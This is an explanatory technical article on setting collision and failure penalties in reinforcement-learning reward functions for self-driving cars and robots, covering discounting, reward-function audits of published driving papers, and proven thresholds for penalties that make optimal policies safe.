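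These figures overstate the danger if the car can still change course later. Two seconds before impact, the penalty has 82% of its weight, which gives a car that can still brake good reason to do so. Discounting does the most harm when a decision now commits the agent to a crash much later. The relevant delay is the time between the last chance to avoid the crash and the crash itself. An agent that misses that chance has passed a point of no return, a state from which failure is unavoidable but has not yet happened. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a car that is already too close to a pedestrian to stop. The delay is usually short for braking, but it could be very long for a robot that slowly drains its battery far from its charger.

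Discounting also limits the hidden penalty from losing the rest of a trip. If progress earns at most r per step, all future progress at γ = 0.99 is worth at most r/(1 − γ) = 100r, however long the trip. Half an hour of driving at ten steps per second contains 18,000 steps, so most of the progress lost in an early crash hardly counts. A penalty that continues after the failure adds up in the same way. Thomas and colleagues model failure as a permanent state with a penalty of C at every step, which totals C/(1 − γ) after discounting. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 per step therefore equals a single penalty of 100.

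When a reward function penalises every step, discounting can reverse a preference for crashing. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka's driving reward deducts 0.1 points per step and 10 for a collision, so a car stuck for 500 steps loses 50 points without discounting. At γ = 0.99, it loses only 9.9 points, slightly less than for an immediate collision.

Discounting can also encourage delay. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, a legged robot received its main reward at the end of an episode and small penalties throughout, which were larger while it walked. Those larger penalties were discounted more if the robot walked later, so it learned to wait until the last moment and then run to the target.

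### The task's discount factor and the algorithm's

The letter γ can stand for either the task's discount factor or the algorithm's, and Knox warns against confusing them. The task's discount factor is part of the problem's definition and determines how researchers should score a finished policy, and so which policies are optimal. The algorithm's discount factor is a training setting, which in the deep learning papers Knox has seen is never above 0.999 and usually no higher than 0.99. A lower value tends to make learning more stable, but moves the quantity the algorithm optimises further from the task's real objective.

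Knox gives two reasons for leaving discounting out of tasks with a natural end. People don't judge outcomes by exponential discounting, so discounting makes the reward function a poorer match for what they want. It also makes returns harder to interpret. In the lava world, an undiscounted return of −20 means 20 steps, but a discounted return must first be converted to steps. Discounting keeps the total finite in a task that goes on forever, but the total for a trip that ends is finite without it.

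Nearly all the driving papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed still used discounting in training, because it helps algorithms learn. Knox accepts this, and treats the algorithm's discount factor, γ, as a separate decision. A designer who does the same has to check the penalty twice, once without discounting and once with the algorithm's γ. With K = 150r, the undiscounted reward function correctly ranks parking above a certain crash 100 steps ahead. An algorithm that trains with γ = 0.99 reverses that ranking, because K would have to exceed 173r. Raising γ to 0.999 lowers the threshold to about 105r, but the algorithm may not learn reliably at that setting.

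## Testing a reward function by the crash rate it accepts

Anyone who knows a reward function, the length of its time steps and the rules for ending an episode can check the crash penalty on paper. Knox and colleagues devised eight quick checks for faults in reward functions and applied them to published research on self-driving cars. Two of the eight concern the crash penalty. The parked-car test checks whether a drive that ends in a crash gets more reward than staying parked. The crash-rate test calculates how often a car can crash before it scores lower than a parked one.

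The survey covers 19 papers. Most come from leading robotics and machine learning venues, where the team took every paper it could find on reinforcement learning for driving. The rest come from respected venues that focus on driving. The team arbitrarily chose ten of the 19 for close study. Of these, only the CIRL paper fully stated its reward function, discount factor, time step and termination rules, so the team wrote to the researchers behind the other nine to fill the gaps. The team then dropped one function because a collision appears to be impossible in its task, which left nine.

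### A crash halfway or a car that never leaves

The parked-car test compares a car that drives faultlessly until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays in its parking space. People would prefer the parked car, so it should get the higher return, but seven of the nine reward functions gave it the lower one.

Four of the nine reward functions appeared earlier: those of Dosovitskiy and colleagues; Liang and colleagues (CIRL); Min, Kim and Huh; and Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka. The others are by Isele and colleagues (2018), for crossing intersections; Jaritz and colleagues (2018), for a racing game; Cai and colleagues (2019), for driving through crowds; and Wang and colleagues (2020) and Toromanoff and colleagues (2020), both for town driving in the CARLA simulator. Each function has its own scale, so only the order within a row matters.

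| Reward function | Crash halfway | Parked | Full trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaritz and colleagues | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Liang and colleagues | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Min, Kim and Huh | 667 | 0 | 1,354 |
| Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Wang and colleagues | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
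| Isele and colleagues | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Cai and colleagues | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(The published totals for Min, Kim and Huh are slightly too high, and the published crash return for Cai and colleagues, −516, doesn't match the terms listed beside it, which give −2,342. The table uses the recalculated figures. Neither correction changes a result.)

The function by Min, Kim and Huh, which deducts 10 points for a collision, shows how the sums work. As calculated earlier, a one-kilometre trip at 80 km/h earns 1,350 points for speed. The car also earns half a point for each overtaking manoeuvre and loses a quarter of a point for each lane change, and Knox and colleagues assume 17 of each. The full trip then earns

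$$1350 + 17 \times 0.5 - 17 \times 0.25 = 1354.25$$

and a crash halfway earns half of that minus 10, or about 667. Cars in this task must drive at 40 km/h or more, so none can park. The comparison is instead with a car that never goes onto the road and earns 0. The crash would score lower only if the penalty exceeded 677 points, about 68 times its actual size.

Some of the other penalties are smaller still. Jaritz and colleagues deduct nothing for a collision, which may be reasonable in a racing game. Dosovitskiy and colleagues multiply collision damage by 0.00002. Knox and colleagues give a damage scale from 0 to 1, so wrecking the car loses 0.00002 points, while driving one metre earns 1. The weight is small enough to suggest a mix-up over units, but whatever the units, a collision would have to lose the car about 500 points to change the result.

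### Kilometres per collision

Only the functions of Isele and colleagues and Cai and colleagues rank the parked car above the crash, and the crash-rate test is meant for functions like these. It uses the break-even condition from utility theory, in which p is the probability of a successful trip. Rearranging that condition gives the number of successful trips per crash at which driving and parking are equally good:

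$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G_{\text{idle}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{idle}}}$$

The numerator is what a crash loses compared with parking, and the denominator is what a successful trip gains over parking. Adding half a trip, for the one that ends in the crash, and then multiplying by the trip length converts the fraction to kilometres per collision.

Isele and colleagues give 1 point for crossing the intersection, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each 0.2-second step. Knox and colleagues assume a left turn about 20 metres long that takes four seconds, or 20 steps. A successful turn returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and a crash halfway returns −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. Waiting until the 20-second time limit returns −1. Turning and waiting therefore have the same expected return at 9.1/1.8, or about five, successful turns per crash, which is 0.11 km per collision.

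This result depends on the points lost by waiting as well as on the penalty of 10. When something blocks the car's view of the intersection, the time limit in this task is 60 seconds, so a car that waits the full time loses 3 points instead of 1. If nothing else changes, the function then accepts a crash for every 1.9 successful turns. It therefore accepts a higher crash rate when the view is blocked, which is when a careful driver would wait longer.

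The strictest of the nine functions is by Cai and colleagues. It deducts 0.1 points for each 0.1-second step, another 0.1 if the car accelerates or brakes, and 1000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision at v metres per second. It gives no reward for arriving, so driving only helps by ending the step penalties sooner. Their best system took 29.6 seconds on average to drive 40 metres, which scores about −31, while standing still for the full two minutes scores −120. At the average speed of 1.35 metres per second, roughly walking pace, a collision loses about 2,326 points. The function accepts one crash for every 25 successful trips, or one every 1.02 km.

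This result is sensitive to the speed at impact. If the car hit someone at 5 metres per second and the other figures stayed the same, the penalty would be 25,500 points and the break-even distance about 11 km. Making the penalty grow with the square of the speed is sensible, but this function still accepts far more crashes than people would tolerate on a road.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues used police-reported crashes among American drivers, of whom those aged 16 and 17 crash most often per kilometre. They estimated the rate for a drunk driver of that age by applying a 37-fold increase in risk, taken from an earlier study of drivers at or above the legal alcohol limit. None of the nine functions requires a car to drive more safely than the drunk teenager. The function by Cai and colleagues would accept a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. This implies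 very roughly 2,000 km per crash for the drunk teenager and 75,000 km for a sober one.

The seven functions that fail the parked-car test have no break-even rate below 100%, but dividing the penalty by the reward per kilometre, as before, still gives the distance between crashes at which the two balance. In the function by Min, Kim and Huh, the reward for driving 7.4 metres offsets the penalty for a crash. The penalty would have to rise from 10 points to about 2.7 million to raise that distance to 2,000 km.

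The crash-rate test also works outside driving. It requires a safe default with a guaranteed outcome and a risky option that can turn out well or badly. Knox and colleagues give the example of a video game in which the player can finish the level immediately, or stay to collect more points and risk dying when time runs out. A designer can then compare the break-even probability with the risk people would accept.

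### How much depends on the assumptions

These returns are estimates based on rough assumptions about a trip. Where a paper didn't give a route length, Knox and colleagues usually assumed one kilometre. They also assumed that the car avoids all unnecessary penalties before it crashes and earns about as much progress reward as it can. A clumsier car would earn less before its crash, but in most of the seven failures the margin is hundreds of points, while the crash penalty is 10 or less.

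Placing the crash halfway also matters little. In the function by Toromanoff and colleagues, a parked car collects 25 points before the episode ends, while a moving car can earn 1 point per 0.1-second step and loses 1 point for crashing. A car driving at the target speed therefore outscores the parked one if it survives for a little over 2.6 seconds.

The team scored trips without discounting, which favours functions that reward progress at every step. In the example from Min, Kim and Huh, the crash lies 675 steps ahead. Discounting with γ = 0.99 would reduce its penalty from 10 points to about 0.01 at the start of the trip.

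One of the seven failures is less certain. Wang and colleagues reward the car for matching a target speed that the agent can raise or lower. Knox and colleagues keep the target at 60 km/h while the car stands still, which loses it about 6,000 points. If the agent could keep lowering its target towards zero, it would avoid most of that loss. With the reward for keeping its distance from other vehicles, it would end up with roughly 2,000 points, compared with 550 for a completed trip. The function would then pass the parked-car test, but only because never setting off would score more than completing the trip.

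The human crash figures are the roughest part of the comparison. Police reports miss many minor bumps that a simulator would count as collisions. The figures also average over all kinds of road, while the task used by Isele and colleagues covers only an intersection, where crashes are more likely per metre. Even if the comparison were wrong by a factor of ten, the strictest function would still accept 200 times the drunk teenager's crash rate. And no one would accept a driver who crashes on one left turn in six, so the crash rate per trip at the intersection is clearly too high even without a human baseline.

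The results are harder to generalise to driving research as a whole, because the papers date from 2020 or earlier and nine functions are a small sample of a field that has grown a lot since. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers that use one simulator, CARLA. Knox and colleagues didn't calculate returns for the nine papers they studied less closely, but after reading them thought that a similar share of the reward functions would give the crash the higher return.

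### Tuning by trial and error

Eight teams of driving researchers told Knox and colleagues that they had designed their reward functions by trial and error. The teams wrote down a weighted sum, trained an agent on it, looked at how the agent behaved, and changed the weights or the terms until they were satisfied. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning more broadly, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward function the same way.

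This process could produce a crash penalty that is too small. The designer judges the penalty by its effect on one learning algorithm after a certain amount of training. A heavy penalty may teach an unskilled agent to stay still, so the designer lowers it until the car drives. The penalty should generally rise again as the agent improves, but a designer who is happy with the car's behaviour has no reason to revisit it. Knox and colleagues observe that low collision penalties in the surveyed work partly served to get agents exploring. They also suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the agents they used for tuning, which would mean the weights were chosen for a less skilled driver.

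Designers also have little other guidance. The terms of a driving reward have different units, such as metres, seconds and collisions, and most designers have no principled way to convert one into another. (A later section discusses money as a possible common unit.) Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning has four paragraphs on designing a reward when there is no agreed measure of performance. In 2024, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* still argued that driving research puts too little emphasis on the design phase.

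Knox and colleagues object to trial and error when it means changing the definition of the task because it is hard for a particular algorithm. They think trial and error is fine for tuning a shaping reward, provided the designer keeps that separate from the reward that defines the task. They also think it is fine when an agent's behaviour shows designers that they had misunderstood what they wanted. If a test car brakes so late that its passengers are frightened, for example, the designer may realise that passenger comfort belongs in the reward.

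### What experts do when someone is watching

Booth and colleagues studied trial-and-error design directly, using the small grid world described earlier, in which an agent tries to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. In their first experiment, which involved no human designers, they generated 5,196 reward functions and trained agents on each one under several settings of a simple learning algorithm. They ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger during training.

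The rankings for γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect in a smaller test with 107 functions. On one of these functions, agents trained with an algorithm called DDQN averaged 232,055 steps without hunger out of a million, while agents trained with another algorithm, A2C, averaged 107 steps. A designer who picks the reward function that performs best is therefore largely picking one that suits the current algorithm and settings.

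The researchers then watched the study's 30 participants do the same job by hand. Participants could choose the reward function, the algorithm and its settings, and could earn a $10 bonus if their agent was among the ten best. Each tried about four reward functions. Almost all (97%) added shaping rewards, although the available algorithms could learn the task without them.

At some point, 83% of participants judged the four conditions one by one instead of adding up rewards. One participant reasoned through three of the conditions and then said of the fourth, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value". Still, half of the participants named a specific fault at least once before changing their reward function, so the process wasn't pure guesswork.

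When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the participants' submitted reward functions had a best policy that solved the task, but only 47% did when the two were in opposite corners. One participant had warned that an agent might collect positive rewards at the water instead of looking for food. That participant's own function gave 0.5 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty, and it failed in the opposite-corner layout for this reason. On a longer walk, small rewards for staying put have more time to add up. A crash penalty tuned on short routes can fail on long ones in the same way.

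Tuning also led people to discard good reward functions. Twenty-two participants tried several functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layouts. Of these, 15 had earlier tried a function that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. One of the 15 had tried a function that scored 138,092 with DDQN but submitted one that scored 1,031.

The study makes the driving results less surprising, but it doesn't measure how often experts set a crash penalty too low, because no catastrophe can happen in its task.

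### Three recent driving rewards

The fault has persisted since the survey. Three papers from 2025 and 2026 give enough detail for at least a rough parked-car test, although all three omit the route length. They are not a representative sample, so they can't show how common the fault is now.

*SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator that runs many driving scenes at once, and a driving policy trained to demonstrate it. The policy earns 2 points per metre along the route and 45 for reaching the goal. Hitting another vehicle loses 6 points and ends the trip. A car moving slower than 1 metre per second loses 0.05 points per step but gains 0.08 if it is neatly in its lane, so a parked car could collect at most 45 points over a 1,500-step episode. A car that crashes halfway through a 100-metre trip gets 100 − 6 = 94 points. Crashing halfway scores more than parking on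 any trip longer than about 51 metres.

The function narrows the gap a little by also deducting points as a collision gets closer in time. A car that closes steadily on another vehicle over ten seconds would lose about 12 points this way, twice the collision penalty. Together the two deductions offset nine metres of progress. The system has no safety limit outside the reward. Zhu and colleagues say the weights took "extensive iteration", which sounds much like the process the eight earlier teams described.

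Still, their trained cars did not drive recklessly. In test scenes, where a collision didn't end the trip, 80.1% of cars reached their goal and 4.6% hit another vehicle. As in the earlier examples, a safe full trip earns the most, so a capable agent has an incentive to avoid collisions even though the reward function fails the parked-car test.

*Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* uses a simpler reward. It gives 1 point per metre and a small bonus for speed, and deducts points for straying from the middle of the lane and 40 points for a crash. The paper doesn't give the reward for completing the route. A car parked in the middle of its lane earns 0, so on any route longer than about 80 metres, a car that keeps to the middle of its lane and crashes halfway scores higher than a parked one. Again, only the reward discourages crashes.

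The published results suggest that the routes are long enough. The weakest version of the system completed 17% of its drives but had an average return of 176.5, while the best completed 49% and averaged 217.2. If failed drives earn about the same in every version, the averages for all four are consistent with about 155 points per failed drive. Failed drives include those in which the car left the road or ran out of time, so this is only a rough estimate for crashes, but it is well above 0.

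In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained cars on traffic recorded in American cities. A car driving at the desired speed earns 0.7 points per step, plus 0.1 per metre. It loses 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and it gains 25 for arriving. A parked car earns 0. If the steps last 0.1 seconds, as they do in the simulation, two seconds of driving earn back the penalty for hitting a pedestrian. Crashing halfway through a trip therefore scores more than staying parked if the trip lasts more than about four seconds.

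The reward function is only part of Li and Okhrin's design, however. They also estimate the risk the car poses, by combining the probability of a collision with the likely harm, and train the agent to keep the total below a set limit. The parked-car test does not cover that limit, so it would be wrong to fail the whole system because of its reward function.

Their experiments do show what the reward function achieves by itself. An agent trained without the risk measure posed an average risk to other road users of 0.398 on their scale. The full system with the strictest limit reduced this to 0.071. Subtracting the same risk measure from the reward, with no separate limit, gave 0.158. In four traffic situations described in detail, the agent trained on the reward alone collided in two and, in a third, squeezed past a cyclist on a narrow road with oncoming traffic. They picked these situations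 to illustrate ethical dilemmas, so the collisions are weak evidence of how often the agent crashes in general.

### What the tests miss

A reward function can pass both tests and still be wrong. Suppose it rewards the share of the route completed and deducts an enormous amount for a crash. It then ranks the parked car correctly and accepts very few crashes. But Knox and colleagues point out that this measure of progress gives the same average score to a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway and to one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. They would much prefer the service that cancels.

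The tests also can't detect missing terms. A function with no term for passenger comfort gets the same result as one that includes it, because neither the parked car nor the crash involves an uncomfortable ride that ends safely. A function that passes for collisions with vehicles may still penalise hitting a pedestrian too lightly, so pedestrian collisions need a separate calculation with a lower acceptable rate.

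Both tests compare driving with not driving, so they don't test the choice between driving fast and driving slowly. Suppose the designer of the highway reward by Min, Kim and Huh raised the collision penalty to 2.7 million points, enough to match the drunk teenager. Driving at 80 km/h instead of 60 km/h would still earn 450 extra points per kilometre, so the higher speed would score better as long as it caused less than one additional crash every 6,000 km. That limit is still far too high, since a sober teenager crashes about once every 75,000 km, but the designer would notice the problem only by comparing the two speeds directly.

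The crash-rate test also needs a standard for comparison, and many tasks have no data comparable to the police records on teenage drivers. Knox and colleagues found no established method for measuring how well a reward function matches the interests of the people it affects. Their own comparison sets only a very loose bound, because a reward function would pass if the crash rate it accepts were slightly lower than that of a drunk 17-year-old.

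For faults that appear only after training, Knox and colleagues suggest a different comparison. The designer takes a recorded drive that contains the unwanted behaviour, edits it just enough to remove the behaviour, and calculates the return of both versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward function probably encourages the behaviour. This could catch a car that circles for reward, or one that hugs the centre of the track and takes corners badly, as the cars of Jaritz and colleagues did. But it only works on behaviour that someone has already noticed.

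## How large a penalty must be to make the best policy safe

The parked-car and crash-rate tests can show that a penalty is too small, but not that it is large enough, because they compare only a handful of policies and the optimal policy may not be among them. Since 2021, several groups have proved that if the failure penalty K exceeds some threshold, every optimal policy is safe. The threshold can be ten times the reward for a single step or ten million times, depending mainly on how long an agent can keep collecting rewards after failure becomes unavoidable, and on how large a part chance plays.

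### The point of no return

A car may not have hit a pedestrian yet but already be too close to stop. Thomas and colleagues call such a state irrecoverable, meaning that it is not itself a failure but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) describes the same boundary using the "viability kernel", the set of all states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. An agent passes the point of no return when it leaves the kernel. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses this idea, but requires the policy to avoid failure even if an adversary chooses the disturbances.

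A designer can list the failures, such as collisions, but usually can't list the states from which a failure is unavoidable, because they depend on the speed, the brakes and the road surface. The penalty therefore comes with the crash, some time after the mistake that caused it, and in between the car may still earn the full reward for speed. The penalty must be large enough that, at the last moment when the agent can avoid the crash, staying safe earns more than the rewards on the way to the crash minus the discounted penalty.

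The required penalty depends on H, the largest number of steps that can pass between the action that makes failure unavoidable and the failure itself. For a car that can only brake or accelerate, H is at most the number of steps it needs to stop.

### A bound for a world without chance

Thomas and colleagues prove their bound for deterministic tasks, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. Every reward lies between r_min and r_max. Failure is permanent, and the agent loses C points at every later step. The proof compares the best outcome possible after an unsafe action with the worst outcome the agent would have to accept after a safe one.

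After an unsafe action, the agent fails within H steps. At best it earns r_max at each step until then and loses C at every step afterwards. Earning r_max forever would be worth r_max/(1 − γ), and from step H onwards the agent does worse than that by r_max + C at every step. Its return is therefore at most

$$\frac{r_{\max} - \gamma^H\,(r_{\max}+C)}{1-\gamma}$$

After a safe action, some policy can avoid failure forever. Even if that policy earns only the minimum reward at every step, its return is r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is therefore certain to be better if

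$$r_{\max} - \gamma^H\,(r_{\max}+C) < r_{\min}$$

which rearranges to

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

If C satisfies this condition, an optimal policy that starts in a safe state never takes an unsafe action. (Thomas and colleagues count H from the state that the unsafe action leads to, which strictly makes the exponent H + 1. At γ = 0.99 this changes the first term by only 1%.)

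Written as a single penalty, K = C/(1 − γ), and with rewards between 0 and 1, the condition becomes

$$K > \frac{\gamma^{-H}-1}{1-\gamma}$$

This is the formula derived earlier by comparing a parked car with a car heading for a certain crash. The proof extends it to every policy in every deterministic task with the same reward range and H.

| Longest delay H | K needed at γ = 0.9 | K needed at γ = 0.99 | K needed at γ = 0.999 |
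|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 18.7 | 10.6 | 10.1 |
| 100 steps | about 376,000 | 173 | 105 |
| 500 steps | about 8 × 10²³ | about 15,100 | 649 |

The threshold depends on the reward range as well as the delay. If the agent instead loses up to 1 point per step and never gains any, the threshold for H = 10 at γ = 0.99 rises from 10.6 to 110.6. A safe agent might then lose a point at every step forever, which totals 100 points after discounting, so failing has to be worse than that.

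For a car that needs three seconds to stop, at 30 steps per second, H is 90 and the threshold at γ = 0.99 is about 147. The highway reward by Min, Kim and Huh deducts only 10, and it would need to deduct 2.7 million to match the drunk teenager's crash rate. The theorem's threshold is far lower than that because the theorem leaves out chance. It assumes that an action either makes a crash unavoidable, and so incurs the full penalty, or doesn't. On a real road, driving faster only adds a small risk of a crash, so the penalty has to be much larger to outweigh the reward for speed.

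### Testing the bound on simulated robots

Thomas and colleagues built the bound into a training algorithm, SMBPO. It learns a model of how the robot moves and uses it to simulate short sequences of future steps, so the agent can learn from simulated failures as well as real ones. Before each round of training, SMBPO recalculates C from the formula, using the highest and lowest rewards seen so far.

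The true H was unknown, so the researchers guessed. They tried 5 and 10, found that 10 worked slightly better, and used it throughout with γ = 0.99. A larger H would have been a safer guess, but errors in the model build up over longer predictions.

The researchers trained four simulated robots to move forward: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged ant and a humanoid. The cheetah failed if its head touched the ground, and the others failed if they fell over. Averaged over five training runs, SMBPO earned at least as much reward as four safety methods that don't learn a model, with far fewer failures. That comparison mixes the effects of the penalty and the model. A fairer test compares SMBPO with the same algorithm at C = 0, which learned the tasks about as quickly but failed more often. When the researchers fixed C by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer failures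 but slower progress on the task.

The results support the penalty, but they don't confirm the guarantee, since the robots still failed during training. Thomas and colleagues do have a theorem for agents with an imperfect model, provided the model predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one. The agent values each action by the worst state in its set. If at least one action still has a value of r_min/(1 − γ) or more, the action with the highest value is safe. In unfamiliar situations the sets are likely to be large, so there may be no such action, and then the theorem doesn't guarantee safety. The researchers also departed from the theorem in practice. Always assuming the worst made the agent too cautious to explore, so SMBPO averages over its models' predictions instead.

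### A finite threshold, and no upper limit

Massiani and colleagues prove that in deterministic tasks there is a finite penalty threshold above which every optimal policy is safe and also earns the highest return of all safe policies. A penalty above this threshold therefore doesn't distort the task by, for example, making the agent needlessly cautious.

Beyond the point of no return, every policy eventually incurs the penalty, so the best possible return falls without limit as K grows. Where failure is still avoidable, a safe policy never incurs the penalty, so the best possible return can't fall below that of the best safe policy. At some finite K, crossing the point of no return is therefore always worse than staying on the safe side. An optimal policy that starts on the safe side then never incurs the penalty, so raising K has no further effect on it.

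The argument works only if the world is deterministic and H has an upper limit. If a doomed agent could postpone failure for arbitrarily long, discounting could shrink any finite penalty to almost nothing. This is a problem for smooth continuous-time models, which often predict that a system just past the point of no return will take arbitrarily long to fail. Massiani and colleagues note that this doesn't match observations of real systems, and suggest adjusting the model. The theorem also covers only tasks in which no failure is acceptable. If the designer allows some risk, a penalty alone may not be enough, as a later section explains.

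Their formula gives thresholds close to those of Thomas and colleagues. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the thresholds are at most 12.7, 177 and about 15,300 for delays of 10, 100 and 500 steps. The threshold grows roughly in proportion to $e^{H/\tau}$, where H is the delay and τ = −1/ln γ is the number of steps after which a reward keeps 37% of its weight. At γ = 0.99, τ is about 100 steps. A more short-sighted agent needs a very large penalty if failures come late, because at γ = 0.9, τ is 9.5 steps and every 9.5 extra steps of delay multiply the threshold by about 2.7.

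A longer horizon doesn't always reduce the penalty needed. Consider a robot on a shelf that loses 1 point per second until it reaches the far end, five seconds away, where it can stay without losing more. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 point per second during a one-second fall and then breaks. With τ = 0.2 seconds, the penalty for breaking must exceed 59. The threshold falls to 4.4 with τ = 1 second, but rises to 5.4 with τ = 10 seconds because the robot gives more weight to the points it will lose crossing the shelf.

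Massiani and colleagues also simulated a satellite that is lost if it comes too close to the planet or drifts out of radio range. They used γ = 0.6, which makes the agent very short-sighted, and tried several reward functions:

| Reward function | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 point for being stationary at the target height | any penalty above 0 |
| 1 point for being near the target height at any speed | 111 |
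| up to 2 points lost per step for speed and thrust | 136 |

A satellite that passes the target height too fast to recover still earns the reward for being near it, so the penalty has to outweigh the rewards earned after failure becomes unavoidable. Many driving reward functions have the same weakness, since they reward speed whether or not the car can still stop.

Besides raising K, designers can therefore withhold reward from agents that are already doomed, or penalise an earlier event in the chain that leads to failure. Penalising the robot when it leaves the shelf, instead of when it hits the ground, removes the delay caused by the fall. Similarly, designers could penalise a car for driving too close to the vehicle ahead to stop in time.

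### Agents rewarded for randomness

Many training algorithms, including SAC, reward the agent for acting partly at random, which helps it explore. They add α times the policy's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its choices are, to the return, where α is called the temperature. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) points out that no finite penalty makes the optimal policy completely safe for these agents, because that policy gives every available action some probability, including the fatal ones.

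Suppose the agent has one safe action and one fatal action, and the safe one is worth G points more. The optimal policy chooses the fatal action with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{G/\alpha}}$$

With G = 10 and α = 1, the probability of making the fatal choice is about one in 22,000. An agent that faces the same choice 1,000 times would have about a 4% chance of making the fatal one at least once. The penalty has to grow with the temperature α. At α = 5, the probability is 12% per choice, and G would have to rise to 50 to bring it back to one in 22,000.

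Massiani and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. For any small probability δ, there is a finite penalty above which the policy gives each fatal action a probability of at most δ whenever failure is still avoidable. There is also a finite penalty above which the most likely action is always safe. This second result is useful because developers often switch off the randomness after training and let the agent take its most likely action.

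A high temperature can also make a sufficiently penalised agent stay further from danger. Near a cliff edge, the agent has fewer safe actions to choose from, so it can't act as randomly and earns less entropy reward than it would further away. In a small grid world with a cliff, agents trained at higher temperatures took longer routes further from the edge, but any fixed penalty eventually failed as the temperature rose.

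The team then trained agents to balance a pendulum, with a penalty of 90 for tipping past 90 degrees. The reward encouraged a tilt of 40 degrees, which was too far for the motor to hold. At every temperature, the agents tilted the pendulum towards this target but stopped while they could still recover it. Agents trained at higher temperatures kept it closer to upright and withstood stronger random disturbances, which the researchers had not included in training.

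In a similar experiment with the one-legged hopper and a penalty of 500, higher temperatures again made the robot more robust, but it hopped more slowly. Some agents collected the reward for staying upright by standing still, which may be the safest policy for a hopper but doesn't do the task.

### When chance plays a part

In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch how their bound might extend to tasks with random outcomes. They call an action dangerous if it leads to failure with probability at least p, however well the agent acts afterwards. They assume that any dangerous action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. In the example below, with rewards between 0 and 1, the condition that decides the penalty is

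$$C > \frac{1-q\gamma^H}{q\gamma^H - p}$$

Suppose H is 10, γ is 0.99, every dangerous action has at least a 2% chance of causing a failure within ten steps, and every other action can keep the risk below 1%. The equivalent one-off penalty is then about 12,100, compared with 10.6 in the deterministic case.

The formula works only if qγᴴ is greater than p, which requires a clear gap in risk between dangerous actions and the rest. Thomas and colleagues remark that q can't exceed p, which would mean this condition is never met. That is true if risk varies smoothly from one action to the next, as it mostly does on a road, and the formula then gives no usable penalty.

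Nangue Tasse and colleagues treat chance more fully in *ROSARL*. In their setting, every episode ends in a safe or an unsafe terminal state. They call a policy safe if it minimises the probability of an unsafe ending, even if that minimum isn't zero. The Minmax penalty is the smallest penalty for unsafe endings that makes every optimal policy safe, regardless of the task's rewards.

Their bound takes the earlier comparison between fast and slow driving to its extreme. A sufficient penalty must outweigh the largest possible gain in reward even when the added risk is as small as it can be:

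$$K > \frac{(r_{\max}-r_{\min})\,D}{\Delta q_{\min}}$$

D is the environment's diameter, the largest number of steps that any policy takes on average to end an episode, leaving out policies that might never end it. Δq_min is its controllability, the smallest non-zero difference in the probability of an unsafe ending between two policies. (Both definitions make sense only for policies that don't choose at random. Random policies could wander for as long as one likes, and could differ in risk by as little as one likes.)

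In the chain of four states described earlier, the goal is two moves from the start, so the diameter is 2. The choice of policy determines whether the agent ends up safe, so the controllability is 1. With rewards between −1 and 0, the formula gives the correct threshold of 2. If the last move works half the time, the agent needs two attempts at it on average, so the diameter and the threshold both rise to 3. If it works one time in ten, they rise to 11.

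For driving, the required penalty is much larger. If a trip has 1,000 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and the smallest avoidable risk is one crash in 10,000 trips, the formula requires a penalty of 10 million. That may be far more than necessary, because the formula assumes that the least risky shortcut could also bring the largest possible gain.

The 2023 version of *ROSARL* also stated the converse, that any penalty below this threshold makes the optimal policy unsafe, whatever the task's rewards are. A one-step choice disproves this. Let task rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let the agent choose between a safe goal worth 1 and an unsafe one worth −0.5. The diameter and the controllability are both 1, so the formula gives a threshold of 1. The penalty is 0.5, yet the optimal policy takes the safe goal. Any penalty above 0 would be enough here, even if the safe goal were worth 0. The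 formula therefore gives a sufficient penalty, but not always the smallest one.

In a 2024 version, Nangue Tasse and colleagues give lower and upper bounds for the Minmax penalty instead of an exact value. They also prove that calculating it accurately is NP-hard, so no efficient method works for every environment unless P = NP.

In practice, an agent can estimate the penalty during training. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to one rule. The agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state and sets the penalty to the difference. The rule needs no tuning and works with any standard algorithm. But it has no separate term for controllability, so it is best treated as a heuristic, especially where small differences in risk matter.

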